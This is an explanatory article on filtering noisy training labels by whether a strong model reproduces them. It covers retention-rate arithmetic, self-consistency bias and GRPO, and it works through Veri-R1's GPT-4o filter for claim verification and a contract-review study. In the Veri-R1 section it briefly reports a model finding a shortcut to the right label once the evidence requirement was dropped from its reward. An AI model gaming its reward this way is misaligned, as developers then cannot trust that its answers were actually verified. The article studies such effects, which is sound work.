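# Filtering noisy training labels by whether a strong model reproduces them, and the bias this creates

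## How an agreement filter works and what its retention rate can tell

Agreement filtering cleans the datasets that developers use to train and test language models. A strong model answers every example, and the developer keeps only the examples where its answer matches the recorded one. This can remove many wrong answers without anyone rereading the data. It also removes examples whose recorded answer is right but which the strong model failed to solve, so the remaining dataset overrepresents what that model already does well. Developers can't tell from the size of the filtered dataset how many of the removed examples had wrong recorded answers.

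### Items, labels and rewards

An item is one example in a dataset. It consists of a question, claim or task and a label, which is the answer the dataset records as correct. For a school mathematics problem, the label is usually a number. In claim verification, where the task is to decide whether a statement is true, the label is a verdict such as "support", "refute" or "not enough information". Many claim verification datasets also include evidence, the sentences or passages that justify the verdict. Programming tasks rarely have only one correct solution, so hidden tests serve as the label, and code that passes them counts as correct.

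Labels determine a model's score on a test set, and they can also determine its reward in training. Reinforcement learning scores a model's attempts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. When an item has a label, a checking program can score an attempt by comparing its final answer with the label and returning 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A rollout is one complete attempt, from prompt to final answer, and an item's pass rate is the share of its rollouts that the checker scores as correct.

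Many of the training runs in this field use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it. The model attempts the same item several times, and the average reward of that group serves as the expectation. Each rollout then receives an advantage:

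advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the two correct attempts more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem in that round.

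All the rollouts in a group often receive the same reward, which leaves the group with no signal. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) give the probability of this as *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G* for an item with pass rate *p* and a group of *G* rollouts. At a pass rate of 5%, about two-thirds of groups of eight carry no signal. Using measured solve rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick put the overall share at 44% for groups of eight.

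The same arithmetic determines how a wrong label affects training. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides wrong labels by whether the model ever produces the same wrong answer. If it never does, the label is inactive, and the item only wastes computation because all rollouts score 0. If it sometimes does, the label is active, and rollouts that reproduce the mistake get a positive advantage while any correct ones get a negative advantage. Inactive labels still reduce the gain from training. When Yang and colleagues trained a small model on 800 mathematics problems, its average on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.8 to 44.5 with 10% inactive labels, but only to 36.1 with 50%. Part of that difference is presumably because 50% inactive labels leave only 400 usable problems.

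### Why a model's answer may differ from the label

A model's answer can differ from the label for at least three reasons. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) reports examples of each in well-known test sets.

When a strong model doesn't reproduce a label, the label may be wrong. In one arithmetic problem, someone has 14 bags of cookies and the question is how many bags of cookies there are, but the label is 2. The item may also be ambiguous or badly posed. Another problem begins with ten stalls of cows, later refers to twenty stalls, and ends with the question of how many cows are in eight of them. Or the item may be sound but hard for the model. In one example, somebody stirs coffee with a pen, which turns out badly "because it got full of ink", and the question is whether "it" means the pen or the coffee. Most of the models tested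 in early 2025 got this wrong, though few human readers would.

In all three cases a filter registers the same event, an answer that differs from the label. Nothing in that event identifies the cause.

Plainly wrong labels may be rarer than badly posed questions. In fourteen text benchmarks with 3,062 questions in total, Vendrow and colleagues inspected by hand every question on which at least one leading model disagreed with the label. They removed 310 questions as badly posed and corrected 26 labels. Both counts are lower bounds, because they did not inspect faulty questions on which every model agreed with the label. "Label noise" therefore has to cover both wrong labels and labels that are only one of several defensible answers.

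Even people find it hard to tell label errors from valid disagreement. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators decided, for 500 pairs of sentences, whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They explained each choice and, at least a month later, judged all the explanations, including their own. A label counted as an error if nobody who had chosen it still stood by their explanation. This left an average of 1.5 valid labels per item, a higher figure than ordinary data would give, because the pairs came from a collection chosen for earlier disagreement. Weber-Genzel and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to judge the same explanations and used its scores to rank the labels from most to least suspect. Of the top hundred, 46 were errors, and nearly all the others were valid labels on items with more than one valid label. GPT-4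 is several generations old and a current model may well do better, but an item with two valid labels will produce mismatches whichever model is used.

Comparing answers from models of different ability can help distinguish hard items from mislabelled ones. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) collected the answers of 114 models of very different ability. Stronger models match the label more often than weaker ones when a hard item is labelled correctly, but less often when an item is mislabelled. Land and Bikel ranked items by this difference and found that 95% of the 200 most suspect were mislabelled, judged against reference verdicts that GPT-5.4 had assembled from several strong models' opinions. A filter that uses a single model cannot make this comparison.

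### The filter and its four outcomes

As a procedure, the agreement filter is short:

1. Choose a filtering model, the model whose answers will decide which items stay.
2. Let it attempt every item without seeing the label. In claim verification the prompt may already contain the relevant passages, so that the model only has to reason and not to search. Such an attempt is an offline rollout. (In other fields the phrase usually means an attempt made before training starts.)
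3. Compare the answer with the label. The strict version also compares the evidence the model cites with the recorded evidence.
4. Keep the item if everything matches and discard it otherwise.

Some developers run several attempts per item and keep the items whose pass rate meets a minimum or falls within a set range, instead of relying on a single match.

The idea is much older than language models. In 1972 Wilson cleaned the data for one simple classifier by keeping only the examples that a related classifier got right. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (Brodley and Friedl, 2011; first published in 1999) extended this to groups of classifiers, each trained on one part of the data and tested on the rest. Their majority filter discards an item if more than half of the classifiers disagree with its label, while their consensus filter requires all of them to disagree. Brodley and Friedl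 also warned that a correct exception to a general rule looks just like a mistake. In *Robust Learning under Label Noise with Iterative Noise-Filtering*, Nguyen, Ngo and colleagues (2019) tried to reduce the loss of useful data in image recognition. They deleted each suspect label but kept training on the picture without it, and any deleted label could be restored in later rounds.

Whatever the version, each item meets one of four fates: a correct label kept, a correct label lost, a wrong label removed or a wrong label kept. Three numbers fix how many items meet each. Let *n* be the share of items with noisy labels ("wrong", for short), *a* the chance that the filtering model reproduces a correct annotation, and *b* the chance that it reproduces a wrong one. In the strict version "annotation" means label and evidence together. Then:

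retention rate = (1 − *n*)*a* + *nb*

remaining noise = *nb* / retention rate

Take a dataset of 1,000 items with *n* = 0.2, *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.1.

| | Model's answer matches: kept | Model's answer differs: discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Label correct (800 items) | 640 | 160 |
| Label wrong (200 items) | 20 | 180 |

The filter keeps 660 items, or 66%. Of these, 20 have wrong labels, so the share of wrong labels falls from 20% to 3%. But 160 of the 340 items it discards, or 47%, have correct labels.

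The formulas also show that filtering multiplies the ratio of wrong to correct labels, initially *n* to (1 − *n*), by *b*/*a*. The kept items are therefore cleaner than the original dataset whenever *b* is smaller than *a*, and how much cleaner depends only on *b*/*a*. A stricter filter that halved both *a* and *b* would keep half as many items, with the same proportion of wrong labels. Requiring matching evidence as well as a matching label lowers both *a* and *b*, so whether it makes the kept items cleaner or only reduces their number has to be measured.

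Much therefore depends on *b*, which varies with the kind of fault. A strong model will almost never reproduce a typing error in a label, but it may reproduce a label half the time if that label follows from a common misreading or is one of two defensible answers. This is awkward for reinforcement learning, because the wrong labels that a filter removes most reliably are the ones no model would produce, which are the inactive kind. Where the filtering model and the model in training make similar mistakes, the wrong labels that the filter keeps will tend to be active.

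### Reading a retention rate

Published accounts of filtering often state the retention rate. He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, for instance, kept about 70% of their claims after filtering with OpenAI's GPT-4o. It is tempting to conclude that about 30% of the labels were bad. The formula allows that reading and a great many others:

| Noisy labels (*n*) | *a* | *b* | Kept | Noise among kept items | Correct labels among discarded items |
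|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 0 | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| 12.5% | 0.8 | 0 | 70% | 0% | 58% |
| 20% | 0.75 | 0.5 | 70% | 14% | 67% |
| 0% | 0.7 | no wrong labels | 70% | 0% | 100% |

The top row describes a perfect model and a dataset with 30% bad labels. The bottom row describes a model that fails on 30% of a flawless dataset, so the filter discards only correctly labeled items. If the filtering model never reproduces a wrong label, *n* can be at most 30%. Without that assumption, the retention rate doesn't measure noise or even put an upper limit on *n*, because a dataset in which every label is wrong also yields 70% retention if the model reproduces 70% of the wrong labels.

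Experiments with planted errors show that a filter's discard rate can differ greatly from the share of labels that are wrong. In one test, Brodley and Friedl took 3,063 satellite observations labelled by type of land cover and corrupted about 106 of the labels (3.5%). Their majority filter caught about 101 of these but discarded 569 items in all (18.6%). On the same corrupted data, their consensus filter caught 92 of the corrupted labels and discarded 266 items (8.7%). Some of the other discarded labels may have been wrong from the start, since nobody could guarantee the original maps, but such errors cannot explain why the two filters gave such different rates for the same dataset.

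Shevchenko and Bruches (2026), in *Data Filtering Methods for Training Language Models*, report the same instability for two newer error detectors, which use a model's predicted probabilities, whereas an agreement filter uses its answer. On a small Russian dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, Confident Learning removed 35.5% of the training items and Dataset Cartography removed 11.0%. On a much larger dataset of forum posts labelled by emotion, Confident Learning removed 3.8% and Dataset Cartography 9.3%. Shevchenko and Bruches take the 35.5% as a sign of heavy noise. This interpretation has some support, because training on the remaining items slightly improved the classifier, while removing as many items at random made it much worse. The detector's choices were therefore better than chance, but nobody checked the removed labels by hand, so the number that were wrong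 is unknown. Each result also comes from a single training run.

Checking a small number of labels by hand would settle it. A random sample from the discarded items and another from the kept items give estimates of the noise rate in each group. Averaging the two rates, weighted by group size, gives an estimate of *n*, and *a* and *b* can then be calculated from the same figures.

### Self-consistency bias

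Self-consistency bias means that a filtered dataset overrepresents items for which the filtering model already gives the labelled answer. It arises even when every label is correct, because discarding items where the model's answer differs from the label removes those that are too hard for the model.

Self-consistency bias is easily confused with self-consistency voting, which improves a model's answers by sampling several and choosing the most common one. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) describes experiments in which a model answered each question 40 times. According to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), voting works because different sound arguments lead to the same answer, while faulty ones tend to lead to different answers. Voting selects an answer to one question, whereas self-consistency bias is a property of a whole dataset.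 A filter that compares the voted answer with the label still creates this bias, since the model's most common answer can be wrong.

An early and extreme case of this tilt comes from Brodley and Friedl's data on Australian bush fires, where each item is a day labeled from 1 (no fire) to 8 (severe). Before planting any errors, they ran the majority filter, which kept 84% of the days without fire but only 5% of the days with one, or about 49 of 972. They could not tell whether the mismatches arose because the weather measurements were too poor to predict severity or because the severity ratings were too subjective. Filtering the training data raised a decision tree's accuracy on unfiltered test days from 62.0% to 70.6%, which is about what always answering "no fire" would have scored.

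Those test days at least still included the fires. If the same filter had also chosen the test set, nearly 98% of the test days would have had no fire, and a program that never predicted a fire would have looked almost perfect. Self-consistency bias reduces variety and removes hard cases from a training set. It also inflates scores when it affects a test set, especially the filtering model's own scores.

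## Claim verification: keeping only claims where GPT-4o matched label and evidence

Veri-R1 is a method for training small language models to check claims. He and colleagues applied the strict version of the agreement filter to its training data, with GPT-4o as the filtering model. They first described this in October 2025 and published a later version, with the same headline results, in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026.

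### The task and the claims

Given a claim, a model has to label it SUPPORT, REFUTE or NOT ENOUGH INFO and list the identifiers of the passages that justify the label. He et al. were mainly interested in what they call online verification, where the model starts with only the claim and a search engine. It writes a plan, sends up to three queries, reasons about the results of each and then answers. In the offline version, the prompt already contains the passages.

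The training claims came from two datasets. *FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021) contains 87,026 claims that annotators wrote and then checked against Wikipedia's text and tables. One claim is that Martin Berkeley wrote the screenplay of *Red Sundown* from a story by Lewis B. Patten, who often published under three other names. The evidence is two table cells from the article on the film and one sentence from the article on Patten. A model that answers SUPPORT but cites only the film's article has the right label but leaves half of the claim unchecked.

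The other dataset, *EX-FEVER* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2023), contains over 60,000 claims written by annotators, each combining facts from two or three linked Wikipedia articles. It records whole articles as evidence, whereas FEVEROUS records single sentences and table cells.

He and colleagues sampled 3,000 claims per label from each dataset. Aly and colleagues had sorted the FEVEROUS claims into six types by the main challenge in checking them, such as numerical reasoning or telling apart things with similar names, and He and colleagues also took every claim of the rarer types. The pool should therefore have held 18,000 claims or somewhat more. But the training part of FEVEROUS has only 2,241 claims labeled NOT ENOUGH INFO, so He and colleagues must have either taken fewer than 3,000 claims with that label, in which case the pool may have been smaller, or drawn on other parts of the dataset.

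### The filter and three faulty claims

He and colleagues filtered the pool because many claims were ambiguous and some bad examples seemed to disturb training. They gave GPT-4o each claim with "sufficient information" to judge it, which makes this an offline rollout. They kept a claim only if GPT-4o exactly reproduced both the recorded label and evidence. About 70% of the claims passed, though this figure doesn't show how many labels were bad. They drew the final training set from the claims that passed.

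To illustrate problems in the raw data, He and colleagues print three claims with two labels each, apparently the recorded label followed by the one they prefer.

The first claim is "It is illegal in Illinois to record a conversation." According to one passage, Illinois law prohibits recording private conversations without everyone's consent. According to the other, the state's supreme court struck down the old statute in 2014, and the revised law bans only secret recordings of private conversations. The recorded label seems to be REFUTE, but He and colleagues prefer NOT ENOUGH INFO. They call the fault overgeneralization, because the claim is absolute and the law applies only under certain conditions.

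They call the second fault entity mismatch. The claim describes "Honda Racing" as an annual event, but the evidence is a sentence about a motorcycle called the Honda Winner, so it gives no basis for the REFUTE label. The third is incomplete context. The claim is that the actress Jennifer Garner grew up in a city where the Elk and Kanawha rivers meet. One passage covers her career and another places Charleston, West Virginia, at that confluence. The recorded label is SUPPORT, even though neither passage connects her with Charleston.

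The Honda and Garner labels do look wrong, but the Illinois label is harder to fault. He and colleagues comment that it is incorrect to say that all conversations are off limits, which sounds like a reason to call the claim false. Whether the label is right depends on how one reads "a conversation" and on the rules the annotators followed. Aly and colleagues told the FEVEROUS annotators to choose REFUTE whenever the evidence would make them feel misled by the claim. Their example is "Shakira is Canadian", where the article only describes her as a Colombian singer and never rules out a second nationality. The model prompts from He and colleagues allow REFUTE only if the evidence is sufficient to disprove the claim. A model that follows this stricter rule can disagree with a FEVEROUS label that is correct by the dataset's own rule. He and colleagues do not say which dataset the Illinois claim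 came from, but under the FEVEROUS guideline REFUTE would probably be right.

Jiang, Bordia and colleagues (2020) had already found it hard to separate REFUTE from NOT ENOUGH INFO in *HoVer*. They give the example of a claim that Christian Bale starred in a 2010 film by an American director, where the evidence mentions a 2010 film by an English director. The evidence seems to refute the claim, but Bale could have made another film that year. When another annotator relabeled 100 claims, only 63% of the new labels matched the majority's. After the researchers merged REFUTE and NOT ENOUGH INFO into one label, 90% matched. Many labels that an agreement filter rejects in claim verification are therefore likely to be one of two defensible answers, like the Illinois label.

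The Garner claim shows how a faulty label could pass the filter. GPT-4o very probably learned in training where Garner grew up. If it relied on that knowledge, it would answer SUPPORT and cite both passages, and the filter would keep the claim.

### Why the evidence has to match too

A matching label alone is weak evidence that a model has verified a claim. With three possible labels, a model that guesses is right a third of the time, and the wording of a claim often helps it do better. Jiang and colleagues trained a classifier on claims without their evidence, and it got 63.7% of two-way labels right on a set where guessing gives 50%. The wording helped less on FEVEROUS, where a similar classifier reached 58% and always choosing the most common label gives 56%. On FEVER, an older dataset of short claims, such a classifier reached about 62%, against a baseline of 33%.

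People's labels also depend heavily on the evidence they find. In FEVEROUS, annotators' agreement on the label was 0.65, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It was 0.92 among claims for which they had picked identical evidence.

He and colleagues built the same demand into the training reward:

reward = label reward × validity weight + evidence overlap + format reward

The label reward is 2 for the recorded label and 0 for any other. The validity weight is 1 if the model cites all the recorded evidence, 0.5 if it cites more than half, and 0 otherwise. Evidence overlap is the number of passages in both the model's list and the recorded list, divided by the number in at least one of them, so irrelevant citations lower it. The format reward is 1 if the model uses the prescribed tags correctly.

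For the Illinois claim, with REFUTE as the recorded label and the two passages as the recorded evidence, the rewards work out as follows:

| Model's answer | Label × validity | Evidence overlap | Format | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFUTE, citing both passages | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| REFUTE, citing both and two irrelevant ones | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| NOT ENOUGH INFO, citing both passages | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
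| REFUTE, citing only one of the two | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

This also shows how a disputed label affects training with GRPO, which He and colleagues used. Suppose two of four rollouts give the first answer and two give the third. The mean reward is 3 and the standard deviation is 1, so the REFUTE rollouts have an advantage of +1 and the others −1. The model learns to give a definite verdict on a claim where He and colleagues think it should withhold one. Dropping such claims may be sensible even if nobody can say which label is right.

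As an exception, the validity weight is always 1 for claims whose recorded label is NOT ENOUGH INFO, because such claims often have no clear evidence. Guessing without evidence can therefore still raise the reward a little, but only if the guess is NOT ENOUGH INFO. A model that always gives that answer and cites nothing would receive 3 on those claims and 1 on all others, while one that always answers SUPPORT and cites nothing would receive 1 on every claim.

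Two further training runs support the emphasis on evidence. When He and colleagues removed the evidence overlap from the reward, the quality of the model's citations improved for about 40 steps and then declined. When they removed the validity weight, the share of answers in which their Qwen model cited all the recorded evidence fell sharply after about 60 steps. They concluded that the model had found a shortcut to the right label. These results make it plausible that a filter on labels alone would let through lucky guesses, but they concern the reward, and He and colleagues did not try such a filter.

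### How strict the match is

How hard it is to match the evidence exactly depends on what else is in the prompt. He and colleagues say an offline prompt contains the claim, the evidence and some "contextual sentences", but they don't say how many. If there were none, GPT-4o could match the recorded evidence by citing everything it saw. With three recorded passages and three irrelevant ones, only one of the 63 possible selections of at least one passage would match.

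Suppose a model judges each passage correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others. It will then match the evidence for 86% of claims if the prompt holds three passages, 74% if it holds six and 60% if it holds ten. A developer could therefore lower the retention rate by 26 percentage points by increasing the number of passages from three to ten, with the same claims and the same model.

A comparison with human annotators suggests that GPT-4o's task was fairly easy. In FEVEROUS, two people who searched Wikipedia independently chose identical evidence for only 42% of claims. If the second annotator had served as the filter, under the same exact-match rule, at most 42% of the claims would have stayed. For another 27%, one annotator cited everything the other did, plus more. Aly and colleagues expected the recorded evidence to be incomplete, so their scoring did not penalize surplus citations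 up to a limit. GPT-4o matched label and evidence exactly for about 70% of a pool drawn largely from such claims, which makes sense only if the prompt had already greatly narrowed the choice of evidence.

GPT-4o did much worse when it had to search. He et al. report three measures for this setting. Label accuracy counts correct labels, verification accuracy also requires all the recorded evidence, and joint accuracy further requires that there be no extra evidence. Joint accuracy is the closest of the three to the filter's rule.

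| GPT-4o with search | Label accuracy | Verification accuracy | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS | 65.0% | 40.7% | 26.6% |
| EX-FEVER | 54.8% | 26.5% | 24.7% |

On EX-FEVER, nearly all the claims lost after the label check are lost because GPT-4o didn't find or didn't cite an article in the recorded evidence. On FEVEROUS, extra citations reduce the share of claims kept by another 14 points. This affects refuted claims most, because a single contradicting detail is enough to refute a claim and any evidence GPT-4o cites beyond it counts as a mismatch. GPT-4o cited all the recorded evidence for 38.8% of the refuted FEVEROUS claims and exactly that evidence for 4.1%.

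The 70% and the roughly 25% were measured on different sets of claims. He and colleagues do not say whether the FEVEROUS and EX-FEVER test claims also went through the filter. If they did, the contrast is starker, because GPT-4o would have solved all of these claims when given the passages but only about a quarter when using a search engine.

The filter selected claims that GPT-4o could judge from given passages, but in training the small models had to find the passages first. Some of the remaining claims must have been too hard for them. This matters less than it would with a reward of only 0 or 1, because the reward gives partial credit for evidence. Even when every rollout for a claim fails, their rewards can differ, and GRPO can learn from the difference.

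### What training achieved

He and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Llama model, each with about three billion parameters. The table gives joint accuracy for the Qwen model, with search, after different kinds of training. "Supervised" means the model learned to imitate reasoning that GPT-4o had written for the training claims. The last row is a calculation, explained below.

| Joint accuracy | FEVEROUS | EX-FEVER | FEVER | SciFact | HOVER |
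|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 16.9% | 17.6% | 19.0% | 22.8% | 46.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, supervised | 16.3% | 17.6% | 19.9% | 23.8% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, reinforcement learning offline | 19.2% | 18.0% | 30.1% | 28.4% | 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, reinforcement learning online | 28.9% | 31.7% | 49.1% | 38.8% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 14.2% | 15.0% | 26.0% | 24.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-4o | 26.6% | 24.7% | 41.1% | 38.3% | 59.3% |
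| Always "not enough info" or "not supported" | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 50.0% |

Online reinforcement learning raised joint accuracy by 12 points on FEVEROUS, 14 on EX-FEVER, and 30 on FEVER, which was not in the training data. The small model overtook GPT-4o on four of the five sets. Judging by the published percentages, the FEVEROUS test had about 880 claims and the EX-FEVER test about 790, so the gains are much too large to be due to the choice of test claims. Llama also improved, from 13.3% to 19.3% on FEVEROUS and from 17.2% to 28.5% on EX-FEVER.

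The joint accuracy scores need careful interpretation because He and colleagues waived the evidence requirement for claims labelled NOT ENOUGH INFO, so joint accuracy on these claims equals label accuracy. The test sets contain equal numbers of each label, so a program that always answered NOT ENOUGH INFO would get 33.3% joint accuracy on a three-label set, more than any model in the study achieved on FEVEROUS or EX-FEVER.

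On FEVEROUS, most of Qwen's gain, which required exact evidence, came from supported claims, where joint accuracy rose from 10.2% to 30.3%, and refuted claims, where it rose from 0% to 11.2%. On EX-FEVER, about 60% of the gain came from NOT ENOUGH INFO claims, where accuracy rose from 41.8% to 66.9%. Accuracy there also rose from 6.5% to 17.5% on supported claims and from 4.6% to 10.7% on refuted ones. The model learned to find and cite evidence, but on EX-FEVER it also learned to say more reliably that the evidence was insufficient, and the overall score doesn't separate these skills.

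These results don't isolate the effect of the filter, because the supervised, offline and online runs all used the filtered claims. Their results differ widely, so the training method clearly mattered. Measuring the filter's effect would require a run on the same number of unfiltered claims, which He and colleagues don't report. Such a run should have been feasible, since 100 steps of online training took them about 15 hours on two GPUs.

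### What the filter may have discarded

He and colleagues also report no human check of the discarded claims. The nearest substitute is *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025), which used models to find suspect labels and people to judge them. The study covers 1,749 claims from fourteen fact-checking benchmarks, each labelled as supported or not supported by its document. Four models, including GPT-4o, judged every claim, and at least one disagreed with the label on about 40% of them, or roughly 700.

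Seo and colleagues then had other models review the reasoning behind these disagreements. They passed on to human annotators only the 344 claims for which all the reviews were favourable. Of these, 117 had wrong labels and 159 were ambiguous. In the other 68, the label was right and the model was wrong.

By this measure the models look good, since 80% of the claims that reached the annotators had something wrong with them. But an agreement filter discards every disagreement without review. If the reviewing models were right to dismiss the other 350 or so disagreements, a filter that required all four models to match the label would have discarded about 700 claims, about 60% of them with sound labels. The share for GPT-4o alone, which had to match both the evidence and one of three labels, could be higher or lower. Seo and colleagues had also removed vague claims beforehand, so their data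 was probably cleaner than the pool He and colleagues started with. Cleaner data means more sound labels among the discards.

He and colleagues also don't give retention rates for each label, which could differ widely. An overall rate of 70% might mean 70% of each label, or 85% of supported claims, 85% of refuted ones and 40% of those labelled NOT ENOUGH INFO. There is some reason to suspect the second pattern, because with search, GPT-4o got only 43% of the NOT ENOUGH INFO claims right on FEVEROUS and 44% on EX-FEVER, and did better on supported and refuted claims in both sets. If it mislabelled NOT ENOUGH INFO claims about as often when the passages were in the prompt, the filter removed many sound examples of this kind. Sampling equal numbers per label afterwards could restore the balance, but the harder claims would still be missing.

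The filter would tend to keep NOT ENOUGH INFO claims that are unrelated to their evidence and discard those with related but incomplete evidence, which teach a model to notice a gap. In EX-FEVER, every NOT ENOUGH INFO claim based on two articles is unrelated to them, as are about half of those based on three. For the rest, annotators took a true claim and deleted one of its articles. According to *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026), models can solve the unrelated kind by noticing that the topic doesn't fit. Related but incomplete evidence is harder, because a model may take the overlap for proof and answer SUPPORT. GPT-4o would also know many of the deleted facts.

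Something similar may have happened to the rare challenge types that He and colleagues deliberately included. Human annotators reached opposite verdicts on some FEVEROUS claims that required counting many table cells, where a small mistake reverses the answer. GPT-4o could easily miscount too, and each such mistake would remove a sound claim.

A stronger filtering model would lose fewer claims in this way. GPT-4o wasn't the strongest model available even when Veri-R1 appeared. A few months earlier, Seo and colleagues had tested twelve language models, including GPT-4o, and OpenAI's o1 performed best. The models of late 2026 are much stronger than both. They would probably solve more of the hard claims, but they could not settle the Illinois claim, because its label depends on the rulebook.

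### HOVER, a test set that GPT-4o also filtered

He and colleagues also used GPT-4o to filter one of their test sets, HOVER. In this dataset, built by Jiang and colleagues, each claim draws on up to four Wikipedia articles and is labeled SUPPORTED or NOT SUPPORTED. He and colleagues found many of the claims ambiguous, so they had GPT-4o select those with "clearer, more objective judgments" and limited the test to claims that draw on two articles. They do not explain whether GPT-4o had to match the label and evidence exactly, as with the training data, or rated the clarity of each claim. They report 448 claims per label, but their percentages fit 500.

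GPT-4o then reached a joint accuracy of 59.3% on this set, its highest on any of the five. Self-consistency bias would produce such a result, but there are more ordinary explanations. All eleven models in the comparison did best on HOVER, including the untrained Qwen model with 46.3%. One cause is that half of the claims are NOT SUPPORTED and He and colleagues scored these on the label alone, so a program that always gave this answer would get 50%. The claims themselves also seem easier. On supported claims, where the evidence had to match exactly, GPT-4o scored 50.6% on HOVER and at most 44.0% on the other sets, while untrained Qwen scored 27.0% on HOVER and at most 10.2% on the others. The limit to two articles could explain this, and so could a filter that removed claims that are hard for every model.

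If filtering HOVER with GPT-4o biased the set in its favour, GPT-4o's lead over other models should be larger there. Its lead over the untrained 3B Qwen model was 13 points on HOVER, but 22 on FEVER and 15 on SciFact, a set of scientific claims. He et al. describe no filter for FEVER or SciFact. GPT-4o's lead over the 7B model was also smaller on HOVER than on any other set. However, HOVER is the only set where the trained Qwen model did not overtake GPT-4o. The sets differ in too many ways for either pattern to prove much.

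Requiring GPT-4o to search for evidence in the test probably weakened any bias from the filter. If it had taken the test under the same conditions as the filter, and the filter had required an exact match, it would have scored close to 100% on the claims that passed. Because it had to find the evidence itself, its earlier success with given passages was a much weaker guarantee that it would succeed on the test.

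A direct test would run GPT-4o and several models of similar ability from other developers on a random sample of HOVER's two-article claims, including those GPT-4o rejected. It would then compare each model's score on the whole sample with its score on the claims that passed the filter. All the models should score higher on the claims that passed, because the filter removes bad labels and claims that are hard for every model. If GPT-4o's score rose clearly more than the others, the difference would be its advantage from having been used as the filter. People would still have to read the rejected claims to find out how much of the rise shared by all the models came from removing bad labels.

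When Seo and colleagues compared model rankings before and after their corrections, they took the simpler precaution of leaving out all four models that had helped find the suspect labels.

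## Claims and contracts: matching the verdict alone, or keeping the uncertain cases

Veri-R1's filter kept a claim only if GPT-4o matched both its label and its evidence. Two other projects from 2026 selected training data for similar tasks by different rules. In the first, on contracts, the researchers checked only the label, but they also had human-marked evidence, so they could measure what a label-only check lets through. In the second, on claims, the researchers dropped the items a model confidently got right and kept those it was unsure about.

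### Contracts with the evidence held back

Companies often record the verdict of a document review but not the passages behind it. Nayakanti, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence*, asked how much of that evidence a small model can find after training on labels alone. They used ContractNLI, a dataset that pairs every contract with the same 17 statements. The label for each pair is "entailment" if the contract supports the statement, "contradiction" if it conflicts with it and "not mentioned" otherwise. For the first two labels, annotators also marked the passages that justify the label. Nayakanti and colleagues used these passages only for measurement, not for selection or training.

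The researchers selected training data by rejection sampling, in which a model generates many answers and only those that pass a check become training examples. Each answer consisted of a label, a short explanation and quotations from the contract, and it passed if its label matched the item's existing label. Qwen3.5-9B, which they later trained, and the larger Gemma-4-31B each attempted all 7,191 training items once. Qwen got 32 more attempts at each item it failed, and Gemma got 8.

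| Attempts | Items with a matching answer |
|---|---|
| Qwen, one attempt | 78.0% |
| Gemma, one attempt | 82.2% |
| Both models, one attempt each | 86.2% |
| Both models, with the extra attempts | 96.5% |

The retention rate rose by 18 points although the labels did not change. With only three possible labels, a model whose answers vary will match many labels by chance if given enough attempts, including wrong ones. On items that both models had missed at first, Qwen matched the label within eight further attempts 52% of the time, and the larger Gemma only 13%. A match after many attempts is therefore weak evidence that a label is right.

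A matching verdict is also weak evidence that the model found the right passage. Among the 4,303 retained items with evidence marked by annotators, the first matching answer quoted at least one marked passage in 83% of cases. In the other 17%, or about 730 items, the answer gave the right label but quoted no marked passage. Requiring only one marked passage is a lenient test. Across all 4,303 items, the first matching answers contained only about 53% of the marked passages, so an exact-match rule like Veri-R1's would have rejected many more items.

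Nayakanti and colleagues raised the 83% to 90% by preferring, among the matching answers, those whose quotations appear word for word in the contract. Even selecting with the help of the hidden evidence reached only 91%, so for about 9% of these items no matching answer quoted a marked passage. The wording of the statements probably explains some of these lucky matches. A program that always gives the most common label for each of the 17 statements, without reading the contract, gets 66% of the test labels right.

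With claims about well-known facts, a model can also rely on what it already knows. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) removed the sentences a model had cited and asked it again. On FEVER, GPT-4o-mini kept 45% of its original accuracy after the first removal and 22% after the fourth, although a model that relied on the cited sentences should usually have switched to "not enough info". Some of this persistence is legitimate, because the remaining sentences may also support the claim. A developer could still use the same test as a filter, and it would probably catch the Jennifer Garner claim, which GPT-4o could label SUPPORT without any passages.

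### What training on the matching answers achieved

Nayakanti and colleagues then trained Qwen on one matching answer per item. For comparison, they trained another copy on the full, unfiltered set of labels, without explanations or quotations. They tested both copies by asking for evidence as well as a label.

| | Untrained | Rejection sampling | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy | 74.7% | 79.7% | 89.6% |
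| Share of marked passages quoted | 35.1% | 41.1% | 41.5% |
| Share of quoted passages that annotators had marked | 83.0% | 85.9% | 88.2% |
| Evidence score (F1, combining the two rows above) | 0.493 | 0.556 | 0.564 |

Both methods improved the evidence, and the difference between their evidence scores could easily be due to chance. Label accuracy differs by ten points, but each method had only one training run.

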